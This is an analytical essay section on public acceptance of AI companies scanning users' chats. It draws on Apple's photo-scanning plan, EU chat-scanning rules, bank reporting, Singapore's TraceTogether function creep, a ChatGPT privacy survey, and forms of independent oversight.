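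Monitoring by an AI company should be less frightening than monitoring by a government, because the worst penalty a company can impose itself is a ban, while a government can imprison people. But company monitoring carries some of the same risks if the company refers users to the police.

In the United States, monitoring by companies rather than the state may remove a legal protection. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but it doesn't apply to a private company unless the company is acting as the government's agent. An AI company can therefore search everyone's chats without a warrant and give the police what it finds. Even when the FBI asks for customers' data, Americans are divided on whether technology companies should share it. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 35% said companies should always or usually do so, and 31% said rarely or never.

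Storing the data creates other harms, whoever stores it. Europeans in FRA's survey worried most about criminals accessing their messages (62%), followed by foreign governments (49%). If an AI company keeps flagged chats for two years, criminals could steal them. For Europeans who use ChatGPT or Claude, a foreign government has the most power over the company.

Some of these differences from state surveillance raise public acceptance and others lower it, and nobody has measured how large each effect is for AI companies. Cases where companies have already monitored people's private affairs may be more informative. The closest is the scanning of messages and photos for child sexual abuse material, in which companies search everybody's private files to find and report a few offenders.

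### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already checked photos on their own servers, but Apple wanted the phone to do the matching so that Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match.

The phone would compute a hash of each photo with a program called NeuralHash, which was designed to give the same result for a resized or slightly edited copy. It would compare this hash with a list of hashes, each supplied by at least two child protection organisations working under different governments. The phone would then attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the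 matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the user to the American clearing house for such cases.

The threshold of 30 is the reason Apple could promise so few false alarms. Suppose that each of a user's n photos has an independent chance p of matching by accident. When n × p is small, the chance of at least t accidental matches is roughly

(n × p)^t / t!

For its calculations, Apple assumed that each photo had a one in a million chance of a false match. Someone with 100,000 photos would then expect 0.1 false matches, and the chance of 30 would be below one in 10^60. The formula overstates the protection because it treats photos of the same scene as independent, but Apple's published estimate of one in a trillion left a large margin for that error.

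This calculation covers accidental matches but not sabotage. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same hash. An attacker could in principle have sent someone harmless-looking pictures that would set off the system. Apple said a second, secret hash on its servers would filter out such pictures before anyone reviewed them.

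Fourteen security researchers, including some of the inventors of modern cryptography, raised a more basic objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which could not be fixed with better mathematics. The phone compares photos with whatever is on the list, and its owner can't check what that is. A government could order Apple to add pictures of a banned protest, and the phone would search for those too. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, the researchers argued that scanning on the device is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. Apple said it would refuse government orders to add such pictures. Its critics replied that a company can't promise to disobey the law in every country where it sells phones.

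Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also began to offer end-to-end encryption for photos in iCloud. End-to-end encryption lets only the user's own devices, or the sender and recipient of a message, read the content. In 2023 Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, made much the same arguments as the critics. He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance.

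The withdrawal shows that experts and campaigners objected, but the wider public may have disagreed. For a 2023 paper, Lisa Geierhaas and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Germans about scanning on the device and in the cloud. Most would accept scanning on the device to fight child abuse and terrorism, but support was much lower for less serious crimes. Most supporters shared the experts' worry that the system could be abused, and only 20% said they were not worried.

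The objection to scanning on users' devices applies less to AI chats, which normally reach the company's servers before anyone scans them. Apple would have learned less about its users from its plan than from scanning on a server, yet the plan caused a greater outcry, partly because people think of a phone as their own property. The objection about the list applies more strongly to chats, because an AI company's classifiers can look for any subject that can be put into words, and users can't inspect them either.

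### The EU rules in December 2026

EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, so messaging companies need an exemption before they can scan them. A temporary exemption had existed since 2021, but it expired on 3 April 2026, leaving providers without a specific legal basis for scanning (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). On 23 July the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to a replacement (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, allows companies to scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It still does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The companies that scan are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, according to Reuter's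 *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

The EU has still not agreed on permanent rules, which opponents call "Chat Control". The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, even encrypted ones. The Council dropped the obligation to scan in November 2025, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The European Parliament wants companies to search only for known images, only in the messages of particular suspects, and only with a judge's permission. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the other side was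 considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but Reuter describes a document leaked on 1 December in which Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, proposes that the voluntary rules no longer explicitly protect them. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning messages on the device before they are encrypted, an approach Apple abandoned. According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The member states' ambassadors discussed the matter on 2 December without resolving the main disputes, and the last planned round of talks is on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules continue to apply until 2028.

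Probably none of this covers AI chats. The temporary regulation concerns "interpersonal communications services", meaning services that connect people with each other rather than with a chatbot. An AI company that scans chats in Europe would therefore rely on general data protection law. If that is right, Europeans' messages to friends have more specific legal protection against scanning than their messages to ChatGPT.

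### How the question shapes the answer

Supporters and opponents of message scanning both claim that a large majority agrees with them. The European Commission polled 26,270 adults in all 27 member states in the summer of 2023, while its proposal was under debate. Its *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023) reports that 87% supported service providers "detecting child sexual abuse material and grooming conversations in messages" in cases of "a significant risk of child sexual abuse on a specific platform". When asked about end-to-end encrypted messages, 83% were in favour.

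In 2021, Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and one of its negotiators, commissioned a YouGov poll of 10,265 people in ten EU countries. In *Poll*, Breyer describes the subject as the "automatic searching of all personal electronic mail and messages of each citizen" for suspected child pornography. Only 18% supported this, and 72% opposed it.

The Commission's wording mentions only what the search finds. It doesn't say that the software must also examine innocent people's messages or that it makes mistakes. The restriction to risky platforms also makes the search sound narrow. Before answering, respondents had read that providers sent 1.5 million reports of abuse from the EU in a year. Breyer's wording mentions everyone whose messages the software would examine, and he adds in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control*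 that respondents to his poll learned about the high risk of false positives. A sensible person could therefore answer yes to the Commission's question and no to Breyer's.

Martin Höpner, a political scientist whom Breyer quotes, accused the Commission of asking only "sunshine questions", meaning questions that can hardly produce an unwelcome answer. The poll asked respondents, for instance, whether they agreed that the exchange of child abuse material should be left undetected. Höpner had already made similar criticisms of the Commission's surveys from 1995 to 2010 in *How the eurobarometer blurs the Line between research and propaganda*, written with Jurczyk. The Commission did tell people that detection tools may interfere with privacy, so the poll wasn't completely one-sided. But it presented the results selectively. It reported that 96% consider detecting abuse at least as important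 as online privacy. It could also have reported, from the same answers, that 38% consider privacy at least as important as detecting abuse.

Wording may not explain the whole difference between 87% and 18%, because the two polls took place two years apart and in different sets of countries. Comparisons within a single survey are better evidence. In 2021 YouGov asked British adults about end-to-end encryption for the NSPCC, a children's charity. According to the College of Policing's *Support for end-to-end encryption increases* (2021), 33% supported its use on social media and messaging services, but 62% supported it if companies could first ensure children would be protected. In a later YouGov survey of 1,723 adults, described in the NSPCC's *Public backs action to prevent child abuse in private messaging*, 79% wanted companies to try to develop technology to identify abuse in encrypted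 messages. Only 60% of the same people wanted the law to require scanning of private messages, according to a summary by ESCB, a child safeguarding board in Essex.

Other polls fit this pattern. ECPAT (2023), a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation, commissioned a survey of 25,151 adults in 16 European countries and reports that 71% would give up some online privacy if it helped to protect children. But in a poll of minors described by EUbusiness, 66% did not approve of internet providers monitoring their communication for suspicious content, and only 2% thought that scanning all private messages was the best way to protect them. In CEDMO's *Chat Control 2.0* (2026), a survey in nine countries, six in ten people expected the permanent EU rules to make the internet safer, though some of them may still oppose the rules.

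The polls also suggest that many people want conflicting things. FRA found that 77% of people in the EU consider it important that encryption protects their private messages. If 83% still support detecting abuse in encrypted messages, at least 60% must hold both views, because 77% and 83% add up to 160%. They may not know that these views conflict, or they may hope that engineers will find a way to have both.

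A fair question about AI monitoring would have to include both what the company is looking for and whose chats it searches. Sixty percent of the Commission's respondents also disagreed that providers should be free to decide whether and how to tackle child abuse material, and more people preferred a legal duty in certain circumstances (55%) than voluntary action (41%). AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to look for, so even the 87% would not be a clear endorsement of how they monitor users.

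### Where message scanning resembles AI monitoring

Grooming detection is the part of message scanning most like what AI companies do. Software has to infer an adult's intentions from a conversation, just as OpenAI's has to infer whether a man who mentions a rifle is planning violence. In the Commission's poll, 84% supported using AI tools to detect grooming, slightly fewer than the 89% who supported searching for known images. EU governments and the Parliament disagree much more about detecting grooming than about searching for known images, so political agreement may be harder to reach than the polls suggest.

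Searching for known images of child abuse is a much weaker precedent, because possessing such an image is a crime, whereas most writing about violence is lawful. Child abuse is also one of the crimes people are most willing to accept scanning for. The German survey suggests that fewer people would support scanning for most of the other things AI companies prohibit.

A messaging company can deliver an encrypted message that it can't read, so European lawmakers could permit scanning in general and still leave people a private alternative. A chatbot, however, has to process the user's words to answer them, and on most services this gives the company the technical ability to read them. People who want to keep a chatbot conversation from the provider can't simply choose an encrypted service, as they can with Signal for messaging.

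### Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Banks began monitoring their customers for the authorities long before technology companies did. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, a US bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial crime office, usually within 30 days. It must not tell the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not. In the EU, banks must report suspicions whatever the amount.

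Banks monitor customers much as AI providers monitor users. Software checks everyone's transactions and raises alerts, employees investigate them, and the bank reports some customers and may close their accounts. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published figures from 19 of its members. In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it, but most alerts clearly led to no report.

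There is little evidence about what the public thinks of this. In a 2022 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting rules, 79% of Americans said it was unreasonable for banks to share customers' financial records with the federal government, and 83% said the government should need a warrant. As with Breyer's poll, a question about sharing everyone's records will get a more hostile answer than one about catching money launderers. When the Treasury proposed in 2021 that banks should report the yearly flows through every account with more than $600 of activity, strong opposition led it to raise the threshold to $10,000, and Congress never passed the plan. Banks kept reporting suspicious transactions, and hardly anyone protested. People may accept these reports because they are aimed at suspects, but many people may not think about them, since banks are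 not allowed to tell customers about a report.

People have lived for decades with banks that screen all their customers and secretly report some of them, but they may not accept the same from AI companies. Legislators decided which transactions banks must report, and supervisors inspect how the banks do it, whereas an AI company writes most of its own criteria for reporting users. Banks also look at what customers do with their money, while a chat can reveal something a person has only thought about.

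The banks' experience is also a warning about turning voluntary referrals into a legal duty. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a criminal but usually pays nothing if it reports an innocent customer, so it is safer to report when in doubt. AI companies under a similar law would have the same reason to report the man with the rifle, even if their reviewers thought he was probably writing a novel.

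## Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation forbids an organisation to collect data for one stated purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. A company that scans chats for planned violence, whether by choice or under a legal duty, builds up records that would be useful for many other things. Advertisers could use them to find people who are lonely or angry, and immigration officers could use them to find people who have overstayed a visa. People who approve of the scanning probably assume that the company will use what it finds only to prevent violence, and purpose limitation would hold the company to this.

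### The rule in European law

The best-known version of purpose limitation is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not further process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. They therefore have to decide and state what the data are for before collecting them.

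The rule allows some new uses. The GDPR treats scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. For most other uses, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and whether protections such as encryption are in place. An AI company that used flagged chats about violence to train a better violence detector would probably pass this test. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that an organisation can also adopt a new purpose if people specifically consent or the law requires it. The legal exception is large, because any such law overrides a company's promise about how it will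 use data.

Purpose limitation depends on whether a company keeps to its purpose, however serious or minor that purpose is. A company that scanned chats only to prevent massacres would break the rule if it then sold its flags to insurers, while a company that scanned only for spam would respect it as long as it never used the results for anything else. The European Data Protection Board's *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR?* lists collecting only necessary data and storing them for a limited time as separate principles. A company that kept only the dismissed man's sentence about the rifle would be collecting very little, but it would still break purpose limitation by giving that sentence to a firm that screens job applicants. Deleting the sentence after a week would not help if the firm had received it on the second day.

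### How function creep happened in Singapore

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a monitoring system's use beyond its original purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper job that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. This means each step seems to continue the existing use, until the system is doing a different job that nobody debated.

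Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact tracing system, as a phone app in March 2020 and later added a small token for people to carry. The devices used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby for some time, but did not record locations. They kept the data encrypted on the device and erased it after 25 days. The health authorities asked for the data only when a user tested positive. TraceTogether thus collected little data and deleted it early, and its privacy policy also promised to use the data "solely for the purpose of contact tracing", according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data*. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, repeated this promise in June 2020.

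On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the government that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data. The police had already used it in a murder case. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

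The promise failed because an older, more general law had applied to the data all along, and the police eventually had a case serious enough for them to use it. Nobody had redesigned the app or given the police a new power. The same could easily happen to an AI company that promises to use flagged chats only for safety without checking who can legally demand them.

The government acknowledged its error within days, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), and parliament took up a bill in February. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the bill's terms. Public agencies could use the personal data only for contact tracing, except that the police could also use it to investigate seven categories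 of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The restriction overrode other laws. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both, and the agencies had to delete the data after the pandemic.

The UN's Special Rapporteur on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, called this "surveillance creep". Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected in *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021) that the new law restricted the police. It did compared with the Criminal Procedure Code, under which the police could request the data for any criminal investigation. But compared with the government's promise in 2020, the permitted uses grew from contact tracing alone to contact tracing and seven kinds of police investigation. The promise is the fairer starting point because it is what the government told people when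 it asked them to join.

### What the public reaction shows

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore (2021) describes users who felt that the government had broken a promise, some of whom stopped using the app. Rice Media's *Forget The TraceTogether Data* cites a Blackbox Research survey in which 32% of Singaporeans already doubted that the government would use the data only for Covid-19.

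Few people left the TraceTogether programme, however. Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reported that in the month after the disclosure 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. Balakrishnan concluded that Singaporeans trusted the system and the police. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that only 1,155 people had asked to leave by the end of April, when the programme had 4.9 million users. *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) gives a total of about 5,900 requests from January 2021 to April 2022.

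These figures are weak evidence that people accepted police access. The Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* attributes the high take-up partly to a decision to require TraceTogether for entry to some public places, such as malls. Someone who disliked police access but needed to buy groceries had a good reason to keep using it. People could also keep the app but switch off Bluetooth, which Balakrishnan criticised in parliament, and the figures for people who left would not include them. For the same reason, a low number of closed chatbot accounts would be weak evidence that users approve of monitoring.

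The opposition politician Sylvia Lim (2021) argued in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear about police access from the start. If she is right, people objected more to the broken promise than to the police using the data. But fewer people might have joined if the government had been clear.

Balakrishnan defended police access by arguing that it is unreasonable to put a whole class of data off limits when lives are at stake. Few people would want to tell a murder victim's family that the evidence exists but was collected for another purpose. But contact tracing worked only if nearly everybody took part, so an exception that solved one murder could have led to more deaths than it prevented by driving users away. The police hardly needed the exception. Shanmugam (2021), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question*,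 stated that they had not used the data for investigations between February and August 2021.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because new functions are easy to add. This applies especially well to AI companies. TraceTogether could only show the police who had been near whom, but a company that uses a language model to compare chats with written rules can search for a new subject by adding a sentence to those rules.

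### Experiments that vary the purpose

In studies that varied the purpose of surveillance, acceptance has usually depended heavily on that purpose. In the Dutch study by Oomens and colleagues, the type of threat predicted acceptance more strongly than any other factor, including every individual attitude they measured. They also cite a 2023 study by Jessica Vitak and colleagues, in which Dutch citizens worried less about data collection to fight terrorism than for other aims, such as reducing binge drinking. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning*, the survey about scanning photos on phones, found that Germans made a similar distinction between serious and minor crimes.

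Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports a survey experiment that he and Michael Rochlitz ran with 1,000 Americans in late 2022. They asked about an imaginary government platform that would combine facial recognition, video surveillance and official databases to identify people who break the law. Some respondents also read that it could identify people who had joined an unauthorised political protest, a use that many people would consider an abuse. About 41% of these respondents approved of the platform. Approval was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60. Karpa suggests that young people were more likely to see themselves as targets. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed (43% and 40%), perhaps because each side was thinking of the other's protests.

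All these studies tested whether people prefer some purposes to others, not purpose limitation itself, which concerns whether an organisation keeps to the purpose it announced. An experiment on purpose limitation would have to keep the later use the same and vary the earlier promise. For example, every respondent could read that the police obtained a user's flagged chats in a burglary case. A random half would read that the company had always said it might share chats in any criminal case, and the other half that it had promised to use them only to prevent violence. The difference between the two average ratings would be the effect of breaking the promise, which should be large if Lim was right about Singapore.

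### The experiment with ChatGPT users

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant experiment for AI companies, found no effect of purpose. The participants were 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT, with men, Democrats and people with degrees overrepresented. Each participant read 30 short cases in which someone had shared the participant's own ChatGPT conversations, then rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

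Seven features of each case varied at random. The seven possible recipients included a hospital, a big tech company and a government agency, and the recipient was located in the United States, the European Union or China. The eight purposes included fighting terrorism, personalising advertising, assessing mental health and training future AI models. The recipient got either all of the participant's conversations or only those on one subject, such as health or work. The participant had been asked for consent in advance, merely informed, or not informed. The conversations were anonymised or not, and software had removed personally identifying information or left it in. Together, these features give 10,080 possible cases.

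The researchers fitted a linear mixed model, which in simplified form is

rating = average + participant's own tendency + effects of the seven features + error.

The participant's own tendency allows for some people rating everything higher than others do. The table gives the main estimates for appropriateness.

| Change in the case | Effect on the rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | 0.76 |
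| Identifying details left in instead of removed | −2.03 | 0.59 |
| Not anonymised instead of anonymised | −1.36 | 0.58 |
| Informed instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Fighting terrorism instead of improving user experience | −1.41 (not significant) | 1.11 |
| Personalising advertising instead of improving user experience | −0.71 (not significant) | 1.17 |
| Government agency instead of hospital | −0.23 (not significant) | 1.09 |

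The average rating was 37.6, well below the neutral 50. According to the published coefficients, even a case with the most favourable version of every feature would score only about 46. The safeguards made sharing slightly less objectionable but, on average, not acceptable.

Tran and colleagues stress the importance of consent, but their estimates suggest that telling people was almost as good as asking them, and that most of the harm came from doing neither. In *User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic*, Ruoti, O'Neill and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,976 people about systems that decrypt and examine internet traffic on its way to a website. Most respondents recognised legitimate uses for this, but many said they would react badly if they discovered it was happening without their knowledge.

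Some of Tran and colleagues' statistics are inconsistent. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, so for people who were informed it should be −0.37 / 0.71, or about −0.52, but the printed value is −5.42. The printed p-value of 0.60 fits −0.52, so the t-value is probably the mistake. If the estimate were wrong instead, it would have to be about −3.85, and asking for consent would matter much more than informing people. The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union are also identical to those for a big tech company and a university computer scientist, which looks like a copying error and leaves the effect of location unknown. For conversations that were not anonymised, the t-value of −2.36 implies a p-value of about 0.02, not the printed "<.001". The figures for the eight purposes are consistent, and the researchers have published their data, so others can check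 the rest.

### Why purpose made no difference

The study was large enough to detect an effect as large as other research suggests. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for fighting terrorism, and the top of that range is less than 0.03 standard deviations. By comparison, ratings in the Dutch study rose by half a standard deviation when the threat was terrorism instead of disinformation.

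The results may differ partly because the two studies described very different situations. The Dutch respondents read about an intelligence service that had signs of a planned attack and was collecting other people's data. Tran and colleagues' participants read that someone had passed their own chats to an outsider, with no hint that they were suspects. A person who uses ChatGPT for recipes and job applications knows that her chats will not help anybody fight terrorism, so she has no reason to approve of sharing them for that purpose. In terms of contextual integrity, sending the chats to a hospital or a foundation may break norms so badly that a good purpose cannot make it acceptable. An AI company that scans chats for its own safety checks does not send them to outsiders, so the result is weak evidence about whether purpose matters for scanning. It is more relevant to sharing chats outside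 the company.

Random combinations also produced some strange cases, such as a hospital that uses chats to personalise advertising or a charitable foundation in China that uses them to fight terrorism. Some cases were nearly contradictory, with conversations that were anonymised but still contained identifying information. The model estimated one average effect for each purpose across all recipients. If fighting terrorism made sharing with a government agency more acceptable but sharing with a hospital less so, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The researchers did not test for this.

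Participants may also have stopped paying attention to the purpose. Each participant gave 60 ratings, and half the participants finished the survey in under 18 minutes. Consent, anonymity and identifying details came at the end of each case, where a hurried reader might look first. The Dutch respondents rated only six cases each.

Another part of the same survey suggests that ChatGPT users care what their chats are used for. When asked directly whether they would let companies use their chat history, participants gave average ratings of 63 out of 100 for more personalised chatbot answers, 48 for better search results, 33 for content moderation on their social media and 27 for making their posts more popular. These questions were not part of the original study plan, and they varied the service as well as the use. But indifference to purpose would not easily explain a 36-point spread, so the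 design of the vignettes seems a more likely reason that they showed no effect of purpose.

Participants may not have believed the stated purposes. On average they doubted that their chats would stay private (40 out of 100). Someone who expects a company to do what it likes with her data will ignore its stated purpose and look at whether the data still identifies her. If participants reasoned this way, announcing a narrow purpose would do little to increase acceptance unless people had reason to think the company would keep to it.

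A better test would describe the provider scanning its own users' chats, use fewer and more realistic cases, and vary whether the company suspects anyone. Researchers could also repeat the test over time, since people's views may well change as they get used to chatbots. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) repeated a survey experiment in this way in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

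### Four ways to reuse safety logs

Suppose an AI company has told its users that it scans chats to prevent violence, fraud and cyberattacks. Its safety logs contain the flagged chats, their classifier scores and the reviewers' notes. Other departments and outside agencies then ask to use the logs.

Advertising is the easiest use to judge. A company could use a log showing that a man is furious about losing his job to sell him a loan or a home security system. This looks clearly incompatible under the GDPR's test, because advertising has nothing to do with preventing harm, the data are sensitive, and he did not expect anyone to profit from what he confided. It could also corrupt the monitoring itself, because a company that earns money from flags has a reason to flag more people, and users can no longer tell whether a low threshold serves safety or sales. Tran and colleagues' participants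 disliked sharing data both for advertising and for improving the user experience, and did not rate advertising significantly lower.

Immigration enforcement is a harder case because the request comes from a government. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a woman's chat about a violent film, and in the same chat she mentions that her visa has expired. The company wasn't looking for this, but it may keep it for years. Karpa describes a similar reuse of health data, in which US immigration officers use records of 79 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to decide where to carry out raids. Many Americans would object to a company volunteering such chats. In YouGov's 2026 poll, nearly three times as many Democrats ruled out sharing customers' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement as with the FBI. The company can promise not to offer its logs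 to immigration officers, but as in Singapore, it can't promise to refuse a lawful order. Deleting mistaken flags quickly would protect the woman better, because the company would then have no record to hand over.

Protecting the company's commercial interests is a less obvious problem, because it can look like safety. Catching someone who resells stolen accounts protects other customers as well as revenue, but searching the logs for journalists who are investigating the company protects only the company. In December 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, admitted that employees had used the app's data on journalists to look for the source of leaks. A company could try to cover both uses by announcing that it monitors chats "for security". European data protection regulators said in a 2013 opinion that a purpose such as "IT-security purposes" is usually too vague without more detail. If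 vague purposes were allowed, a company could satisfy the rule by choosing one so broad that any use would be compatible with it.

Whether monitoring for cruelty to a chatbot is function creep depends on what the provider has told users. Anthropic's published rules already prohibit sustained and needless cruelty to its models, and it monitors chats to enforce all of its rules, so looking for such cruelty is not function creep, however surprising users may find it. It would be function creep at the imaginary company, which told users that it scans only for violence, fraud and cyberattacks. A reviewer there might open a chat flagged for violence and find no threat to anyone, but see that the user has spent an hour tormenting the chatbot. Members of Singapore's parliament raised a similar problem when they asked what should happen if an investigation into a serious offence uncovers a minor one,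 and Tan (2021) responded to them in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. To be consistent, the imaginary company should close the case, announce a new rule if it wants one, and apply it only to later chats.

Announcing the rule would settle the purpose limitation question, but people could still think that cruelty to software does not justify reading anyone's chats. YouGov's *Do you support or oppose AI chatbot companies banning users* (2026) measures support for banning users over "sustained abusive or cruel behaviour towards the chatbot". The question's wording omits that the company would have to monitor conversations to find this behaviour, so someone could support the ban and oppose the monitoring.

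## Independent oversight

A company's promise to use flagged chats only to prevent violence is worth little if nobody else can check whether the company keeps it. Oversight means that other people have the power to inspect, correct or stop those who do the monitoring. It is independent if the overseers' jobs and budgets don't depend on the organisation they oversee.

People often ask for oversight when researchers let them talk at length, as SurPRISE's participants did. Interviewees in *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (2023) wanted supervision and regular evaluation of police AI. Apart from some concerns about facial recognition, they worried more about how the police would use AI than about whether the police should use it at all. British groups in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) accepted live facial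 recognition for finding high-harm offenders, on conditions that included human oversight, community consultation and openness about who is on the watchlist. These lists of conditions don't show how much oversight affects acceptance, because people may still object to a system that meets them. They also combine several kinds of check, which catch different mistakes.

### Four kinds of check

A requirement for advance permission means that a company or police force has to convince a judge or another outsider before it searches. This can stop an unjustified search, such as a manager's attempt to read a critic's chats, before it harms anyone. The outsider also decides without knowing what the search will find. *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy* reports a survey experiment with 1,200 people on 18 police practices, and suggests that judges who review a search afterwards may find it hard to ignore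 what the police discovered. But a judge who gives permission usually hears only one side and can't tell whether staff will follow the terms of the permission.

Advance permission is also slow. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, the detector raised about a million flags a year. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each flag before staff could open the chat, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a year, the full-time work of nearly 150 judges. If staff needed permission only to act against the 10,800 people whom reviewers consider dangerous, fewer than two judges could do the work, but people could die during the wait if an attack was imminent. A judge could instead give a single approval for a whole category of scanning, such as scanning for planned shootings, but would then know nothing about the individual users.

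Review by the company's own staff is faster and catches many of the detector's mistakes. A reviewer can see that the dismissed man's rifle belongs to a character in his novel. However, staff don't find the plots that the detector missed, and they apply the company's rules even if the rules are unfair. They may also abuse their access. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, often to spy on partners or former partners. Some came to light only because the employee confessed. Anthropic's tamper-proof access log would make such abuse easier to prove, but someone still has to read it, preferably someone from outside the company.

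An outside auditor could do this. Auditors usually examine a sample of past decisions, so they can find errors that nobody complains about, such as a classifier that wrongly flags people who write in a dialect. If a share p of decisions are improper and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the occasions on which staff open users' chats involve a fault, an audit of 300 random openings has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if one employee looks up his ex-wife once among a million openings, the same audit has a 0.03% chance of finding it. Auditors therefore need targeted searches of the log to find rare abuses, as well as random samples to find common faults. Audits also come too late to protect people whose chats staff have already read. To estimate how many plots the detector misses, auditors would have to read chats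 that it never flagged, which would invade more people's privacy.

An appeal lets the user correct the facts. The man can send the company his manuscript, which an auditor would never have seen. This helps him only if the appeal comes with a remedy, such as restoring his account, deleting the flag and telling anyone who received a report about him that it was wrong. Appeals don't help people who don't know anything happened to them. In the example, these include some 990,000 innocent people whose chats reviewers read before closing their cases.

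### How much oversight raises support

The clearest evidence that oversight raises acceptance comes from an experiment in July 2013, a month after the first Snowden disclosures. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* asked 2,002 American adults by telephone whether they would favour or oppose a government program to collect communications. The questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), described the program as covering "nearly all" calls or emails in the country. The wording varied at random in four ways: calls or emails, their content or only data such as times and numbers, with or without the words "with court approval", and with or without a mention of fighting terrorism.

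Mentioning court approval raised support for mass surveillance by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. With about 1,000 people in each half of the sample, chance could account for about four points either way. Support was 41% for collecting only times, numbers and addresses, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was 16% for collecting content with no mention of courts or terrorism. More people opposed than favoured every version, including those with court approval.

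In the European choice experiment on internet providers, people slightly preferred a provider that let police with a warrant watch customers to one that never let police watch them. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) reports that half of Americans thought fighting terrorism sometimes required giving up rights, but few supported warrantless surveillance of communications.

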